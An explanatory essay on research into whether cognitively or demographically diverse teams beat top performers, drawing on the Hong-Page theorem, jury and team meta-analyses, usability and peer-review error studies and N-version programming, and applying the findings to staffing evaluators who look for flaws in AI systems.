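Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejected most of Thompson's critique. On ties, he argued that a tie-breaking rule is enough, since a shopper who can't choose between an apple and an orange still reaches the checkout. Romaniega answered that a rule for choosing between two equally poor solutions doesn't help anyone find a better one. Romaniega is right, but requiring a real improvement easily repairs the premise. Page replied in 2015 that his book had already done so. Romaniega found different wording in the book, and that wording repairs the premise on only one reading of "local optimum", a point where a solver gets stuck.

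The charge of triviality is more damaging. Thompson imagines a pool of six kinds of solver and a die that picks among them. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce all six kinds, and by the diversity premise a team with all six always finds the best solution. The fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be copies of the same one. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one, and a single solver sometimes fails. So the theorem compares a team containing every kind of solver with a single solver.

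Hong and Page introduce their work by asking whether an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty with the highest scores or twenty at random. As Romaniega points out, the theorem doesn't answer this question. The top twenty applicants are twenty different people, and a random twenty may lack someone whose help the team needs.

Hong and Page reply that the identical copies are an artefact of their simplified version, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar. According to Romaniega, the general version gets this result by assuming that the best solvers cluster together. Landemore finds it amazing that a random group of people who think differently could beat "a bunch of Einsteins", though this surprising result depends largely on assuming that a bunch of Einsteins can do no more together than one could alone. Whether the best evaluators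 in a field think alike is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

To show how much depends on the premises, Romaniega proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. One team consists of similar people who never make a solution worse, and some member can always improve it. The other team is much more varied, but one member makes one particular solution worse. If a colleague then reverses the change, the discussion ends in deadlock, so this team sometimes fails while the similar team always succeeds. Romaniega draws no conclusions about society from this, and the deadlock rule is as artificial as the copies. But the theorem shows that one member who sometimes makes a solution worse can be enough to overturn Hong and Page's result.

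### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reran the simulation and also found that random teams won, but she doubted that diversity was the reason. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing the solvers' numbers position by position. On that measure, a solver with the numbers 1, 2, 3 is completely different from one with 3, 1, 2, although both look one, two and three places ahead. Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible on this measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search, and she concluded that the simulation was another example.

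Kuehn considered this the valuable part of her critique. Daniel Singer disputed it in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), arguing that diverse teams do beat random ones when diversity is measured in other ways. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that teams whose members had as many different numbers between them as possible did significantly better than random ones. Random teams seem to succeed because they happen to cover many different steps, so a manager who can arrange that coverage deliberately has no reason to choose members at random.

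For red teamers, the equivalent of coverage is the range of things that the team actually tries, whoever its members are.

### When the experts win

In the original simulation, a solver's success on one circle was mostly luck, because the values were random and a method that worked on one circle was no more likely than any other to work on the next. Grim and colleagues found that the nine best solvers on one circle all used the numbers 4 and 12, while none of the nine best on the next two circles used either number. They argue that such solvers are not experts, since an expert's skill carries over to similar problems.

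They therefore made smoother circles by giving random values only to scattered points and joining these with straight lines. Once the average gap between points exceeded four places, the nine best solvers did better as a team than nine random ones. Their lead was small but consistent. With an average gap of six, the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random ones 0.756. The same step sizes stayed useful on these circles, since a step of one place was good for climbing a slope and a step of twelve for crossing a valley.

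Random teams regained the lead when solvers could have a much wider range of numbers, roughly up to three times the average gap. They also did better relative to teams of top performers when teams were larger, or when all members searched at once from the best point found so far instead of taking turns. In many of the settings, a mixture of top performers and random solvers did better than either kind of team.

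Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, draw a harsher conclusion from their own replication. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but think that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of when it does. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes a modest lesson from the dispute. A coach picks the fastest runners for a relay team, but Hong and Page's model shows that it isn't true by definition that every team should consist of the best individuals. The earlier example of the programmer and the linguist shows the same thing with far fewer assumptions.

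The results on smoother problems suggest that an AI company could use its own records to decide whether to keep its evaluators or try new ones. If the people who broke the last model are usually the ones who break the next, their skill carries over and the company has good reason to keep them. It has more to gain from trying new people if past success predicts little.

### Can someone in the pool see every flaw?

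We can apply the theorem to evaluators by treating the list of flaws found so far as the current solution and the complete list as the best solution. Some of the premises then fit quite well, since no evaluator finds every flaw alone and adding a confirmed flaw never makes the list worse.

The diversity premise is much more demanding. If a list of flaws is missing only one, someone in the pool must be able to find it, whichever flaw it is. The premise therefore rules out any blind spot that the whole pool shares. A pool made up only of computer scientists, like the researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, may well have such a blind spot.

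The premise is that every flaw is visible to at least one evaluator in the pool. Evaluators can't confirm this by asking each other, because none of them can name a flaw that they all miss. An outsider can disprove it by finding such a flaw.

Even if the premise holds, a team of realistic size may not include the right person. Suppose only one of 1,000 candidates can see a certain flaw. A team of twenty chosen at random has only a 2 per cent chance of including that person. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the team grow until it includes everyone it needs. A company that can afford only twenty evaluators would do better to look for someone with the missing speciality than to choose at random, if it can guess what that speciality is.

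The diversity premise almost always fails in Hong and Page's simulation too. Thompson noticed that every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point unless the highest is within reach ahead of it. With a reach of 20 places on a circle of 2,000, the highest point is that close only about 1 per cent of the time. The random teams still did better than the teams of top performers. So if the evaluators in a pool share a blind spot, the pool is no longer guaranteed to find everything, but a varied pool may still find more than a uniform one.

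The assumption that copies add nothing is wrong for most evaluators, since even a second programmer finds some flaws the first one missed. It holds for an automated test that runs identically each time.

The theorem can't apply to verdicts with only two possible answers, such as whether a reply is harmful. Its diversity premise would require someone who can move from the wrong answer to the right one. That person would always be right, which contradicts the premise that the problem is hard for everyone. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (2025) instead builds on Condorcet's jury theorem and looks for conditions under which diversity beats ability when an opinion leader influences the voters.

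Hong and Page also assume that all solvers rank the solutions in the same way, so the team accepts an improvement as soon as one member finds it. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) challenges this assumption in models of science, because scientists with the same evidence sometimes disagree about how good an approach is. Evaluators of AI systems also disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a linguist reports a demeaning phrase but the rest of the team sees nothing wrong with it, the team doesn't add it to the list of flaws.

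In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but thinks critics have overlooked a useful mechanism in it. In this mechanism, which Barrett calls "baton-passing", one person gets as far as they can, and someone who thinks differently continues from there. The formulas for miss rates leave this out because they describe evaluators who search separately and only combine their finds. In red teaming, a linguist might notice that a chatbot becomes less cautious when users write in slang, without getting it to say anything harmful. A programmer could then generate thousands of slang prompts, and a pharmacist could spot a lethal dose among the replies. None of them would have found the flaw alone, and the others couldn't have built on the linguist's observation if the team had shared only confirmed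 flaws.

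## Whether mixed groups deliberate better

People can build on each other's work only if they talk to each other, and in real groups they also keep quiet, defer to confident colleagues and quarrel. Psychologists and management researchers have studied for decades whether mixed groups do better when their members talk before they judge. They studied juries, company boards and student teams rather than red teams, so their results apply to evaluators of AI systems only by analogy.

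### What hundreds of team studies find

The largest meta-analysis, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), pooled 2,638 correlations from 615 reports and found almost no link between a team's diversity and its performance.

| Kind of diversity | What researchers mostly measured | Average correlation with performance | Variation in performance explained | Chance that the more diverse of two teams does better |
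|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender and age | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Time in the job and type of work | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations, assuming that diversity and performance both follow bell curves. A manager who picked the more diverse of two teams would therefore do barely better than one who tossed a coin. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that correlations below 0.1 were too small to matter, and all three are well below that.

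An earlier meta-analysis of 146 studies, *Defying conventional wisdom* (Hans van Dijk and colleagues, 2012), had similar results. It found correlations of −0.02 for demographic diversity, 0.05 for job-related diversity and −0.01 for differences in deeper traits such as personality. Only the job-related correlation differed reliably from zero.

Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of the correlations underlying these averages lie between −0.17 and 0.22, so some mixed teams do noticeably better than uniform ones and others noticeably worse. The type of work explains a little of this variation. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. Red teaming probably resembles research more than routine production, but even a correlation of 0.058 is weak.

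The studies also measured diversity crudely. "Cognitive diversity" usually meant that team members had different degrees, so a physicist and a chemist who look for the same flaws would count as diverse. Nearly half the studies concerned management teams, whose results depend on much besides how well the managers talk to each other. Few were experiments, so a link between diversity and success could arise because successful firms find it easier to recruit varied staff. The meta-analyses are good evidence that not every mixed team will perform better, but they hardly test perspective diversity.

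### Mixed juries

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) showed 29 mock juries in Michigan a half-hour video about the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Fifteen juries had four White members and two Black members, and fourteen were all White. Most of the participants were on jury duty at a county courthouse. Each jury had up to an hour to reach a verdict.

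The mixed juries discussed an average of 30.5 of the 46 main facts of the case, against 25.9 for the all-White juries. They also made fewer false statements, averaging 4.1 against 7.3. Most of the improvement came from the White jurors. Each White juror in a mixed jury was the first to raise 5.3 facts on average, compared with 4.3 in all-White juries, and made fewer mistakes. Black jurors raised 4.7 facts each. Even before discussing the case, 34 per cent of White jurors in mixed juries wanted to convict, against 51 per cent in all-White juries.

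The mixed juries may have covered more facts partly because they talked longer, for about 51 minutes compared with about 38 for the all-White juries. They covered slightly fewer facts per minute. But the extra time can't explain why they made fewer mistakes. The people who scored the recordings could see each jury's racial mix, though they didn't know what Sommers expected to find. Only one jury convicted, so Sommers couldn't compare verdicts, and a jury that mentions more facts doesn't necessarily reach a better verdict.

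Later experiments have confirmed the finding only in part. In *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, Peter-Hagene (2019) varied the defendant's race as well as the jury's. Mixed juries discussed more facts than all-White ones when the defendant was Black, but not reliably more when he was White. In *Racial diversity and group decision‐making in a mock jury experiment*, Hakstian, Evett and colleagues (2022) gave 30 juries a civil case about discrimination in a shop. Juries with two Black members did not talk longer or consider more facts than juries with none, but they were more likely to find for the customer.

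Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera studied how well jurors reason, as Bergold explains in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. They gave 433 people either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. The racially mixed juries analysed the evidence in more depth but were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one. Better discussion can improve a decision only if the group would otherwise have got it wrong, and the racially uniform juries could also tell the two cases apart.

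### Traders and Wikipedia editors

The experiment most often cited for the idea that diversity makes people less trusting involved no discussion. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) had 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America trade stocks for real money, in 30 markets of six traders each. In 16 markets, everyone belonged to the local ethnic majority, while the other 14 each included at least one person from an ethnic minority. The traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded by computer from separate cubicles without knowing who had made which offer.

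All the traders had enough information to calculate the stocks' true values, and a test before trading showed no difference in skill between the two kinds of market. Prices matched the true values 58 per cent better in the ethnically mixed markets. Traders in the uniform markets were more willing to accept offers, especially those far above the true value. Levine and colleagues conclude that people put too much trust in the decisions of others from their own ethnic group.

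Varma (2014), who writes a blog on financial markets, points out that none of the uniform markets consisted of minority traders, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from any difference in how majority and minority traders behave. The finding most relevant to evaluators, that traders' errors were more correlated in uniform markets, is also among the weakest statistically. Levine and colleagues report a p-value just under 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

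Findings from experiments of this type also often fail to replicate. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier asset-market experiments with larger samples, and only 3 of 14 statistically significant findings held up. One that failed was the claim by Eckel and Füllbrunn (2015), in *Thar SHE Blows?*, that markets with more women have smaller bubbles. That claim closely resembles the one about ethnicity, so the result of Levine and colleagues needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

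Wikipedia offers a much larger sample of people who argue in writing. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied more than 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from whether that editor wrote more for articles on American liberalism or conservatism, and graded the articles' quality with software. Articles whose editors were spread across the political spectrum tended to score higher, even after allowing for the number of editors and edits.

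A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplies the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the others. Polarisation is the variance of editors' scores, which run from −1 to 1, so one unit is the difference between a team with identical scores and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds for political articles by about 12 per cent.

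The measure of editors' politics is also rough. Its correlation with the party that editors named in a survey was 0.35, based on only 28 people. Editors also choose what to edit, so those who join an argument with opponents may be unusually patient or determined. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mixed teams might do no better if their members were assigned at random. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) gives some support from another language, since it also treats the political divisions among editors of the Serbian Wikipedia as a strength.

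### Facts that only one member knows

In a mixed group, each member knows things that the others don't. The group benefits only if members share those facts, and many experiments show that they often don't. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when each member's facts point to the wrong choice but all the facts together point to the right one.

Suppose a programmer, a linguist and a pharmacist have to recommend whichever of two chatbots has fewer serious flaws. All three know about chatbot A's three flaws. Chatbot B has six, but each reviewer has noticed only the two in their own field.

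| Reviewer | Known flaws in A | Known flaws in B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Linguist | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7 |
| Pharmacist | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9 |
| All three together | 3 flaws | 6 flaws |

Each reviewer comes to the meeting thinking that A has three flaws and B has two, so they all prefer B. A complete list of the flaws would change their minds, but they may not produce one by talking. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of mentioning any flaw they know about. All three reviewers know about each of A's flaws, so the probability that a given one comes up is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Only one reviewer knows about each of B's flaws, so the probability for each of those is 0.2.

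On average, each reviewer hears about 0.8 new flaws in B, which brings their count to 2.8, still fewer than A's three. They will probably recommend B, and with more confidence than before because two colleagues from other fields agreed. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of mentioning each flaw, the average count for B would rise to four, and they would probably choose A.

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the original experiment, described in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every student read all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information about that candidate's good qualities among the members, fewer than a quarter of groups did. Discussion mostly reinforced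 members' initial preferences.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, where the information needed for the right answer was split among members, were about eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one member knew. Those that mentioned a larger share of the facts known to only one member made better decisions.

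In these experiments, the researchers deliberately arrange the facts so that everyone starts out misled. In many real decisions, the facts that everyone knows point the right way, and a group can ignore the rest without harm. But a mixed team is more exposed to the problem than a uniform one, because more of its knowledge is held by only one member. It therefore gains more from a good discussion but also loses more from a bad one, which may be one reason the average benefit of diversity is so small.

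Disagreement at the start seems to help. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that groups whose members initially preferred different candidates solved hidden profiles more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had begun with the right answer. The members genuinely disagreed, unlike a devil's advocate who has been told to object.

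### Why a mixed group might do better

A mixed group could do better because its members bring different information, because everyone prepares more carefully, or because people defer to each other less. A manager needs to know which, since a newcomer with no special knowledge could help only by getting people to prepare more carefully or defer less.

The hidden-profile experiments leave little doubt that new information improves decisions when people share it. It is much less clear that demographic diversity supplies that information. In Sommers's jury experiment, Black jurors raised more points about race than White jurors on all-White juries did, but hardly more facts about the case. The politically mixed Wikipedia teams discussed a narrower range of topics than the other teams and argued about them in more varied words. Job-related diversity should be a better source of new facts, and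 it has the highest average correlation with performance, though even that is tiny.

White jurors may have made fewer mistakes in mixed juries because they prepared more carefully. Levine and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students read the material more thoroughly if they expected to discuss it in a racially mixed group. Sommers suggests that White jurors were anxious to avoid prejudice. Peter-Hagene's result fits that explanation, since mixed juries discussed more facts only when the defendant was Black. If this is the reason, the extra care may not carry over to tasks where prejudice isn't an obvious concern, such as checking whether a chatbot leaks passwords. However, the discrimination case used by Hakstian and colleagues should have made jurors just as anxious, and the mixed juries in that study covered no more facts.

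Bergold and Kovera found signs of a more general effect. They used a game with Monopoly money to make some students temporarily feel richer and more powerful than others, and groups that mixed the two kinds of student reasoned at a higher level. The students learned nothing about the case from the game, so the benefit must have come from how they treated each other or approached the task.

The market experiment is the most direct test of deference, because the traders all had the same information and couldn't discuss it. *Hidden figures* instead suggests that merely knowing minority traders were present made people think harder. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* argues that prices carry information too, because each bid reveals what a trader thinks a stock is worth. But uniform markets also had bids, so bids can't explain the difference unless traders in mixed markets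 used them better. Less deference is the more natural explanation, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one experiment whose design is disputed.

The evidence is strongest that mixed groups help by bringing in new information, which requires members who know different things. Some experiments also suggest that people prepare more carefully for mixed groups, but this effect doesn't appear reliably. An AI company that wants to search more widely for flaws has better grounds for hiring a pharmacist than for expecting a demographically mixed team of programmers to be more careful. The programmers' backgrounds can still matter if they bring relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with a slur.

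### What mixed groups pay for their differences

The drawbacks of diversity are clearer than its benefits. According to Wallrich and colleagues, a 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues found that differences in personality, values and culture had a correlation of 0.14 with conflict and −0.13 with good teamwork, but almost none with performance. *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort each other into "us" and "them". An older meta-analysis of cultural diversity, by Stahl and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.16 with creativity but −0.02 with performance overall. Culturally mixed teams may have more good ideas but lose that advantage when they try to agree on one.

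Mixed groups can also be slower and more tiring. The mixed juries in Michigan took about a third longer than the all-White ones. Peter-Hagene found that jurors were more mentally drained after deliberating in mixed juries, although the drained jurors performed no worse. Wikipedia editors complained to Shi and colleagues that stubborn opponents made them prove things that seemed obvious to them.

People may mistake this friction for poor work. Wallrich and colleagues found that demographically diverse teams did worse on subjective ratings of their performance than on objective measures. Sommers cites an experiment in which White participants enjoyed brainstorming more in all-White groups, even though mixed groups produced more creative and practical ideas. A company could therefore disband a good red team because its meetings were unpleasant.

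A group may also hear a different view and still give it too little weight. In *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* (The Journal of Politics), Christopher Karpowitz and colleagues put several thousand Americans into juries of six, which had to agree on how harshly to punish a company for causing an injury. Jurors of colour tended to favour harsher punishment, and the more of them a jury had, the harsher its members' private opinions became, but the verdicts were no harsher. Jurors of colour who disagreed with the rest of their jury had less influence on its verdict than White jurors who disagreed just as much.

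The way a group works can reduce some of these drawbacks. On Wikipedia, disputes were less hostile when the two sides were evenly matched, and editors could settle them by appealing to rules on neutrality and sources. A lone editor who challenged a like-minded group fared much worse, and many such disputes ended in bans. Wallrich and colleagues found that the relationship between diversity and performance was slightly more positive in countries where people accept less inequality of power. They take this to mean that teams should spread authority among their members. For a red team, that would be another reason to let a single objection trigger a closer look.

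*The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries* reports a computer simulation in which limiting communication between different subgroups could make a jury more likely to reach the right verdict. In the two-chatbot example, the reviewers could avoid the hidden profile if each wrote down every flaw they knew of before meeting. The combined list would show six flaws in B and three in A, even if the pharmacist was too shy to speak up.

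## Whether separate reviewers find different errors

Reviewers who work alone can't defer to one another and don't spend time in meetings. Much AI testing works this way. Red teamers attack a model separately, raters score conversations one by one, and someone else combines the results. The closest studies come from website design, scientific publishing and software engineering. People who review the same thing usually report very different errors. This may be because each sees something the others can't, but their lists can also differ for reasons that have little to do with diversity.

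### Why two reviewers' lists differ

Chance alone can lead two reviewers to produce very different lists of errors. Suppose a chatbot has 100 equally hard flaws, and two testers with identical training each have a 31 per cent chance of finding each one. Each tester will list about 31 flaws, but only about 10 will appear on both lists. Researchers usually measure agreement by dividing the number of problems that both people reported by the number that either reported. Here that is about 10 out of 52, or just under a fifth. A third tester with the same training would add as much as an equally good outsider, even though the low agreement makes the first two seem to have different strengths.

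Differences in skill are more lasting. The programmer in the earlier example will miss most language flaws no matter how many times they search, so a linguist can find flaws that a second programmer would mostly miss.

Reviewers may also apply different standards. Both testers might see the chatbot answer a grieving user curtly, but only one reports it, because the other thinks curtness is harmless. Their combined list is longer as a result, although neither tester overlooked anything. Counting the errors also takes judgement. If one reviewer complains of a confusing menu and another says users can't find the log-out button, whoever compares the lists must decide whether these are the same problem.

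If evaluators miss errors by chance, a manager can compensate by adding evaluators of any kind. If they miss errors because they lack a skill, the manager needs to add someone who has it. If their standards differ, the manager should settle what counts as a flaw before hiring anyone.

### Usability inspectors

Usability specialists look for the parts of a website or program that confuse people. They either watch users try it or inspect it themselves against a list of design principles, which they call heuristic evaluation. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used data from 11 such studies to work out how the number of problems found grows with the number of evaluators. Their formula is

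Found(i) = N × (1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

where i is the number of evaluators or test users, N is the total number of problems, and λ is the chance that one evaluator finds an average problem. Across the studies, λ averaged 0.31. At that rate, one evaluator finds 31 per cent of the problems, five find 84 per cent and ten find 98 per cent. For a medium-sized project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that up to 16 evaluations would be worth their cost and that four would give the best return on the money.

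The curve fits the data well, but it treats all problems as equally easy to find. For the two programmers in the earlier example, it gives the same underestimate as the deer-counting method. Nielsen and Landauer saw signs of this in their own data, where the model slightly underestimated the number of problems in most of the interfaces. They thought a small positive correlation between what different people found would explain part of the misfit.

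The average also hides large differences between systems. Fifteen people tested an office suite that included a spreadsheet and a word processor, and 76 of the 145 problems each came up in only one person's test. For that suite λ was 0.12, so five users would reveal only 47 per cent of the problems. A general-purpose chatbot is probably more like the office suite than like a telephone banking menu, because people use it for almost anything.

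Skill also made a large difference. When three groups inspected the same banking system, the average non-specialist found 22 per cent of the problems, the average usability specialist found 41 per cent, and the average specialist who also knew that type of interface found 60 per cent. It would take about four non-specialists to match one specialist from the last group, even if the non-specialists missed problems independently of one another.

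Morten Hertzum and Niels Jacobsen later studied how far evaluators' lists overlap and found agreement of 5 to 65 per cent across several methods, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports average agreement of about 17 per cent when evaluators use different methods, tasks and users. This low figure is close to what luck alone produced for the two identically trained testers.

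The Danish usability consultant Rolf Molich ran a series of comparisons in which professional teams evaluated the same product. In 2003, 17 teams examined a hotel's website, nine by testing it with users and eight by expert review. According to Molich's summary, quoted in A List Apart, they reported 340 problems, of which 205 were each reported by only one team and nine by more than half the teams. If each team had a 6 per cent chance of reporting any given problem, about the same share would be reported by only one team through luck. But more than half the teams would almost never report the same problem by luck, so a few problems must have been far more noticeable than the rest.

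The hotel teams also watched different users do different things. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John removed that source of variation by giving four evaluators the same videotapes of four test sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators reported, 20 per cent were found by all four and 46 per cent by only one.

This result also shows that the evaluators' errors were correlated, although people usually cite it to show how much evaluators differ. All four agreed on about 19 problems, but they would have agreed on only about 2 if all the problems had been equally noticeable and 46 per cent had each been found by only one evaluator. Some problems were obvious to everybody, but many were hard to notice, so the evaluators' lists overlapped little even though they tended to miss the same problems.

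Experienced evaluators still find different problems. Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, gave recordings of five users to 19 experienced professionals. The nine who watched sessions led by a moderator each reported, on average, a third of the problems that the nine reported together. In another comparison, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car-rental website. They found more than 200 problems, most of them different, and often disagreed sharply about how serious a problem was. Everyone had watched the same footage, so part of the difference may come from what each thought worth reporting.

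### Errors planted in scientific papers

Nobody knows how many problems a real website has. Researchers studying peer review avoided this uncertainty by planting a known number of errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers caught.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected the number found.

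A second trial at the same journal used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, as Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). If all the errors were equally hard to find and reviewers missed them independently, three reviewers would together find between five and six of the nine in the first paper. They probably find fewer, because some errors were much easier to catch than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment.

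Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors at first. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first account of the trial, compared reviewers who attended a one-day workshop, studied a package at home, or did neither. Two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. After about six months, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

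Adding a reviewer with a different skill looks more promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomised trials, found only two that tested adding a statistical expert, and the published papers improved in both. But both trials took place at a single journal and measured the quality of the final paper instead of counting errors.

The error counts may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. A reviewer from the eight-error experiment later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, declared the paper beyond repair and offered a fuller critique on request. Anyone who stopped there would score three out of eight without necessarily having missed the other five. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped early. But early stopping can't be the main explanation for the low counts,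 because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Fewer than 40 per cent of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection.

Natural errors can be even harder to find. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures of a published heart study for statements that couldn't both be true. The heart study contained 39 such discrepancies. The average reader found fewer than two, 62 per cent found none, and 82 per cent missed the most noticeable one. Many hadn't searched as instructed, since only 30 per cent later described looking for discrepancies in both main tables.

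All 260 readers missed the same discrepancy. The paper's figures implied that a patient had a negative score on a scale of heart failure that has no negative values. If the 39 discrepancies had been equally hard to notice, the chance of every reader missing the same one would have been about one in 6,500, so this was almost certainly a shared blind spot. Cole and colleagues had found it after studying the paper at length. The readers were far less thorough on average, yet they found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed.

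### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as the engineers who relied on majority votes among the versions had hoped.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Those who already had degrees had studied subjects as varied as mathematics, biology and astronomy. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

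Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the programs' recorded rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The excess over the expected number was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

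About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other participants. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the students can't simply have picked up the same bad habit from one teacher.

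### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

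About four years later, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had been more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults. Two programmers can make different mistakes on the same borderline case, so the relevant test is whether their programs fail on the same inputs. The UCLA researchers hadn't reported such a test. The UCLA researchers had also given their programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ.

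Knight and Leveson had a stronger argument than their critics. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures weren't independent. The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines may not resemble industrial software, but Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

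Extra versions still improved reliability in the experiment. According to the figures in the reply, a single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would have built a system much safer than a single program, but would have overestimated its safety by a factor of about forty.

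Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop programs would do little to prevent correlated failures. The model of varying difficulty explains why, since a change of university or compiler doesn't make the hard inputs any easier. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could show that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could test for long enough to count them.

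For decades, cost kept most companies from writing several versions of the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how AI has made extra versions cheap and revived experiments with them.

### New searchers and new opinions

In bug bounties, companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart and colleagues found that a searcher's chance of finding another bug in the same program falls too quickly for higher rewards to make up for it. Newcomers find bugs that earlier searchers missed, so companies benefit from attracting many searchers.

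Some newcomers surely know tricks that their predecessors didn't, and their different perspectives may explain some of what they find. But newcomers also add hours of work, just when the earlier searchers have an incentive to leave for recently launched programmes where the easy bugs remain. People who look and find nothing are also easy to overlook. Bounty records therefore make a good case for recruiting more searchers, but a weaker one for recruiting searchers of a different kind.

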